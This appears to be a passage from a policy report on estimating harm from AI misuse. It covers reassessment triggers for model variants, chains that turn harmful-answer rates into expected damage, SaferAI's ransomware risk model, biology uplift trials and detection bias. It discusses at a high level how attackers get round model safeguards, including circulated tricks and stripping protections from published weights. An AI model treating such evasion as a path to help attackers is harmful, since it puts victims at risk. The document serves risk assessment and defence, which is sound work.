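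Read strictly, the condition would also exclude many harmless variants. If a developer compares two equally able models on four benchmarks, and each is equally likely to score higher on each one, the chance that the new model scores no higher on any of them is only 1 in 16. Terra, for instance, would fail the condition when compared with Sol because it scored higher on the know-how test. The allowances for error and minor increases are necessary, but they leave a lot to the developer's judgement. On a test with 60 questions, two equally able models can easily differ by 5 percentage points, so a real gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise.

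Lightweight benchmarks can also miss a gain because they are too easy. Irregular's short tasks showed little difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, but the 32-step attack did show one. Sol still would not have qualified for the exemption, because OpenAI's own cyber tests showed an improvement and OpenAI described the family as a meaningful step up. A subtler gain might appear only in long tests run by outsiders, and outside testing is one of the duties the exemption removes.

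For forecasting misuse rates, the rule's largest gap is that its benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how often it refuses harmful requests. A fine-tuned copy could match its original on every benchmark and still comply with far more of these requests. The condition on known differences covers the model's tendencies and safeguards, but a developer that hasn't measured refusals may not know of any difference. Running the same set of harmful requests through both models as part of the comparison would take little extra work.

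### When to assess again

The Code also lists changes that should make a developer update its assessment, including further training, new tools, more computation per answer, new uses, and serious incidents with the model or a similar one. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. The evidence from Pro and the Mythos Preview checkpoints supports listing computation and further training.

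Developers have used different rules for when a model needs its own assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective computation, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on judgement. It covered new frontier models, and existing ones if their conditions of use changed so much that earlier reports no longer reasonably applied, for example because users could now fine-tune them.

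A numerical trigger is easier for outsiders to check, but it can miss changes that the number doesn't measure. Under a fourfold rule, a smaller increase in computation could still take a model across a threshold like the one in the 32-step attack. Under a rule based on judgement, the developer can respond to such a change if it notices the change and is willing to delay a release.

Developers have good reason to reuse assessments. The Code suggests spending at least 20 business days on most combinations of risk and test method. If a developer released five minor variants and repeated one such test for each, one after another, the tests would take at least 100 business days and probably reveal very little. The same experts could spend that time on the most capable model. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. Repeating that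 search after a small correction to the model would be wasteful.

Small permitted increases can add up if each new model becomes the reference for the next. If each model may score 3% higher than its reference, the tenth release could score 34% higher than the original, even though no single comparison showed an increase of more than 3%. Requiring every model to stay within 3% of the same original would limit the total increase to 3%.

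The EU Code doesn't clearly rule out such a chain. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, which could exclude a model that skipped outside testing. But a developer might argue that an exempt model has completed everything the Code required of it. Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided the problem by measuring change from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so small changes added up until they triggered a new assessment.

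## How does a rate of harmful answers become an estimate of harm?

A harmful answer causes damage only if somebody acts on it and succeeds. The expected harm from one kind of misuse in a year is therefore the product of a chain of quantities:

expected harm = people trying × chance of a harmful answer that passes the safeguards × chance that the answer helps × chance that the act succeeds × damage per success

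Here an answer "helps" if it lets someone attempt an act that they would otherwise have had to give up.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to break into company networks. With the old model, 20% of them get a harmful answer past the safeguards, 10% of those answers help, 5% of the people helped succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $1 million a year.

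The new model refuses more often, so only 10% get a harmful answer. But it also knows more about networks, and 40% of its harmful answers help:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.05 × $1 million = $2 million a year.

The rate of harmful answers has halved, but the expected harm has doubled. A developer that forecast the halving perfectly and used the rate as a measure of harm would have wrongly concluded that the new model was safer. Halving the rate reduces expected harm only if the chance that a harmful answer helps someone cause harm rises by less than a factor of two.

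### Where a misuse rate fits in the chain

Multiplying a misuse rate by the number of replies covers the first two links together. It gives the number of harmful answers but not the number of people who received them. The forecasts in OpenAI's system cards are model-level rates, so a developer still has to work out what share of the harmful answers its other safeguards would stop.

Developers rarely publish that share in a usable form. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That could mean the share blocked rose from 9% to 90%, which would cut the share getting through from 91% to 10%, or from 1% to 10%, which would cut it only from 99% to 90%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the safeguards get in the way of harmless users, so some of the blocked activity is legitimate.

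For the most severe misuse, the forecasts don't supply even the first two links. Williams and colleagues track twenty categories, but none is specific to cyberattacks or to biological or chemical weapons. Help with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would presumably fall in the same category as help with shoplifting, "non-violent wrongdoing". If it started as a small share of that category, even a tenfold rise would be hard to see.

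OpenAI deals with cyber, biological and chemical risk separately from the forecasts, by testing what a model can do and adding safeguards to match. Researchers who model harm have concentrated on those same severe risks, so the published forecasts and harm models barely overlap. Harassment, for example, has forecast rates but no harm model, and the reverse is true of ransomware.

### Starting from a world without AI

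The chance that an answer helps is hard to estimate directly, because many attackers would have managed without it. Risk models get around this by estimating the harm twice. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the harm that AI adds to one type of attack as

added harm = (attempts × chance of success × damage, with AI) − (attempts × chance of success × damage, without AI)

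and then add up the types. AI can raise any of the three factors. A model that only made attackers faster, for instance, would raise the number of attempts and leave the rest alone.

The research organisation SaferAI has worked this out in detail for cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. They range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices by email to a state that spies on a government. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common and dropped those in which they expected AI to make no real difference.

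One scenario follows criminal groups of about ten people who use ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. The estimates for a world without useful AI are ten such groups, 200 attacks a year by each, a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds, and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is the product of the estimated chances of success at each step of an attack. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimate the chance of each step given success in the one before. Spreading through the victim's network, for example, has an estimated chance of 65%, and collecting the data 90%, but multiplying the chances across all the steps gives a small number, as in AISI's 32-step attack.

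The damage figure adds $650,000 in recovery costs to an average ransom of $165,000 per victim. The researchers calculate that average by assuming that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each and the rest pay nothing.

Many of these inputs are uncertain. For example, the number of groups could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40. The researchers therefore checked whether the estimates imply realistic incomes and ransom totals. Each group member would take in about $210,000 a year before costs, which is believable for a criminal with these skills. If everyone in the ransomware business earned similar amounts, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that a firm tracking cryptocurrency payments counted in 2024. These checks make the ransom estimates more believable, but they don't test the recovery costs, which make up most of the damage, or anything to do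 with AI.

### From test scores to uplift

To estimate the harm when attackers use AI, Murray and colleagues link each factor to a benchmark. They use Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They rank the tasks by difficulty, then ask experts how likely an attacker is to complete a given step with an AI system that can solve a given task and every easier one.

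Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The ransomware scenario requires 50 of these judgements from each expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

Because this takes so much work, people estimated the uplift for only that one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. A computer then draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

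In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm, most of all in the amateur email scenario. An AI system able to solve every benchmark task raised it further. In some scenarios, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the harm. The simulated experts did argue that current tools could mislead skilled attackers, but the researchers also suspect a statistical artefact. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculate an average as

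average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the baseline range is 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The estimated harm then drops by about a quarter, even though the most likely value hasn't changed.

The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware against smaller businesses, in expected damage per year.

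| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value roughly doubles from the first row to the second, but within the first row the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The human experts expected larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

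The benchmarks are also a poor match for some of the steps. The researchers used Cybench to estimate success at extorting the victim because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker can encrypt files, but extortion also involves negotiating a ransom, which is a very different skill. The benchmarks will stop being informative once models solve all the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.7% on OpenAI's own hacking challenges suggests that this will happen soon.

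### Adding the safeguards

These estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. Murray and colleagues leave out safeguards because determined attackers could get around them, but say that the estimate could include another factor for the chance of gaining access. A misuse forecast could help estimate that chance.

It should apply only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose an attack causes $100 million of damage a year without AI and $200 million if every attacker has it. If 30% of attackers can get the help they need, and they are otherwise typical, the expected damage is

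$100 million + 0.3 × $100 million = $130 million.

Multiplying the whole $200 million by 0.3 would give $60 million, but this would be wrong because a partly protected AI model can't prevent attacks that happened before it existed. If attackers could get most of the same help from another company's model, better safeguards on this one would prevent only a small part of the extra $30 million.

Anterola and colleagues account for access with a multiplier. It is 1 for a model offered to the public through an API, lower if only vetted users have access, and can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its protections. They chose the values for illustration, and they rate the evidence on how release conditions affect harm as the weakest part of their risk model.

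A safeguard can also reduce harm by wasting an attacker's time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a risk model for attempts to make a potential pandemic pathogen. Testers who play the attacker measure the effort needed to get dangerous requests answered, and the risk model combines this with how long real attackers might persist to estimate the expected harm per year. If an assistant would save an attacker 100 hours but getting around its safeguards takes 120, it provides no uplift, even though it eventually answers every question. If someone then publishes a trick that works in 5 hours, the assistant saves the next attacker a net 95 hours. A rate of harmful answers measured before the trick spread would be a poor guide to harm afterwards.

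### Evidence from the laboratory

There is no equivalent of the ransomware statistics for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit. The most useful evidence on uplift comes from experiments in which some people have AI and others don't.

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The one exception was a long-form virology test, where the two groups scored about the same.

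The results in the laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with the internet only. The two groups' average experience scores were 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

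Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, too few to show that AI is useless. By a standard approximation, the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate. A later analysis using results from the individual tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

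Small differences per task matter because building a weapon would take many tasks in a row. If the ratio applied separately to three successive tasks, the best estimate of the ratio for completing all three would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, with a range from 0.4 to 18. This trial therefore only loosely constrains a risk model's estimate of the chance of completing a long project.

The internet group's result is the easiest part to reuse for a later model because it doesn't depend on the model. It measures how novices do without AI, which is the baseline any uplift estimate needs. The AI group's result applies to mid-2025 models and to how skilled people were at using them then, so it doesn't set an upper limit for later models.

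How much a better model would help depends on why people failed. If their main problem was handling the equipment, more knowledge would add little. If they failed because the AI gave them wrong advice or they didn't know what to ask, a better model could help a lot. Completion rates alone can't distinguish these cases. Still, the contrast between the two experiments is a reason not to enter a gain on computer-based tests directly into the chain as a gain in real success.

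### A few attackers, mostly unseen

A few people can cause severe harm while barely changing the rate of harmful answers. In the ransomware scenario, ten groups cause about $102 million of damage a year even without AI. If each group sent ChatGPT 50 requests a day and got a harmful answer every time, there would be 500 harmful answers among a reported 2.5 billion daily messages, or 0.02 per 100,000. A sample of 700,000 replies, the size used to measure GPT-5.4's rates, would probably contain none of them.

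Real attacks are also concentrated among a few operations. According to one source used by Murray and colleagues, three operations account for 53% of ransomware attacks, although each supplies its software to many smaller groups. If one such operation adopts a new model, or police shut the operation down, the harm could change far more than the number of people misusing AI does.

A harm estimate can be checked against known cases, but these are a biased sample. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and some keep quiet to protect their reputations. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses from cybercrime complaints in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues put the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Part of that gap arises because the larger figure covers the whole world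 and includes spending on defence.

Developers' reports on misuse have a similar bias. Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report as evidence that AI was already giving attackers meaningful help. Such a report can prove that a kind of misuse happens, but it covers only what the company's monitoring detected.

Skilled attackers are probably harder to catch, so a developer's records probably underrepresent them. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and 10 professionals misuse a model, and the developer detects 500 of the amateurs but only one of the professionals. The ratio of amateurs to professionals would be 500 to 1 in the records, when the true ratio is 100 to 1. If each amateur does $1,000 of damage and each professional does $10 million, the professionals cause 99% of the harm, and the developer has missed nine of the ten. Trends in the records can also be misleading, because better monitoring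 would raise the number of detected cases even if misuse stayed the same.

### Multiplying guesses

Critics object that such models multiply guesses together and present the result as a measurement. Suppose each of the five links in the chain could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 12. If they all go in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 243. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that there are no reliable estimates for the unlikely but very damaging events that matter most here. It adds that past attempts to estimate the probability of such an event were heavily contested because they needed so many assumptions.

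The estimates from SaferAI's human experts partly support the critics. One expert, who had apparently ignored the baseline, put a factor at a third of its baseline value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a purely verbal assessment. For example, OpenAI judged that a predicted 40% rise in disallowed sexual content did not materially change GPT-5.6 Sol's overall risk. That judgement may well have been right, but it depends on the same links as the calculation. Because OpenAI didn't state them, readers can't tell how much harm it attributed to each reply, or how large a rise it would have considered material.

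SaferAI's model, by contrast, shows where its simulated experts disagreed. For example, they disagreed about whether an AI system that can exploit a flaw in web-server software would also be better at gaining administrator rights inside a network. Researchers could test that directly and replace the experts' guesses with a measurement.

The reply is most convincing when a developer compares two models, because some of the guesses then cancel. If a successful attack costs the same with either model, the ratio between the two estimates of harm is the same whether that cost is $300,000 or $3 million. The reply is much weaker when a developer or regulator wants to know whether a model is safe enough. A limit of $1 billion of expected damage a year would fall inside the plausible range in both rows of the ransomware table, so the calculation could not show whether either kind of AI exceeded it.
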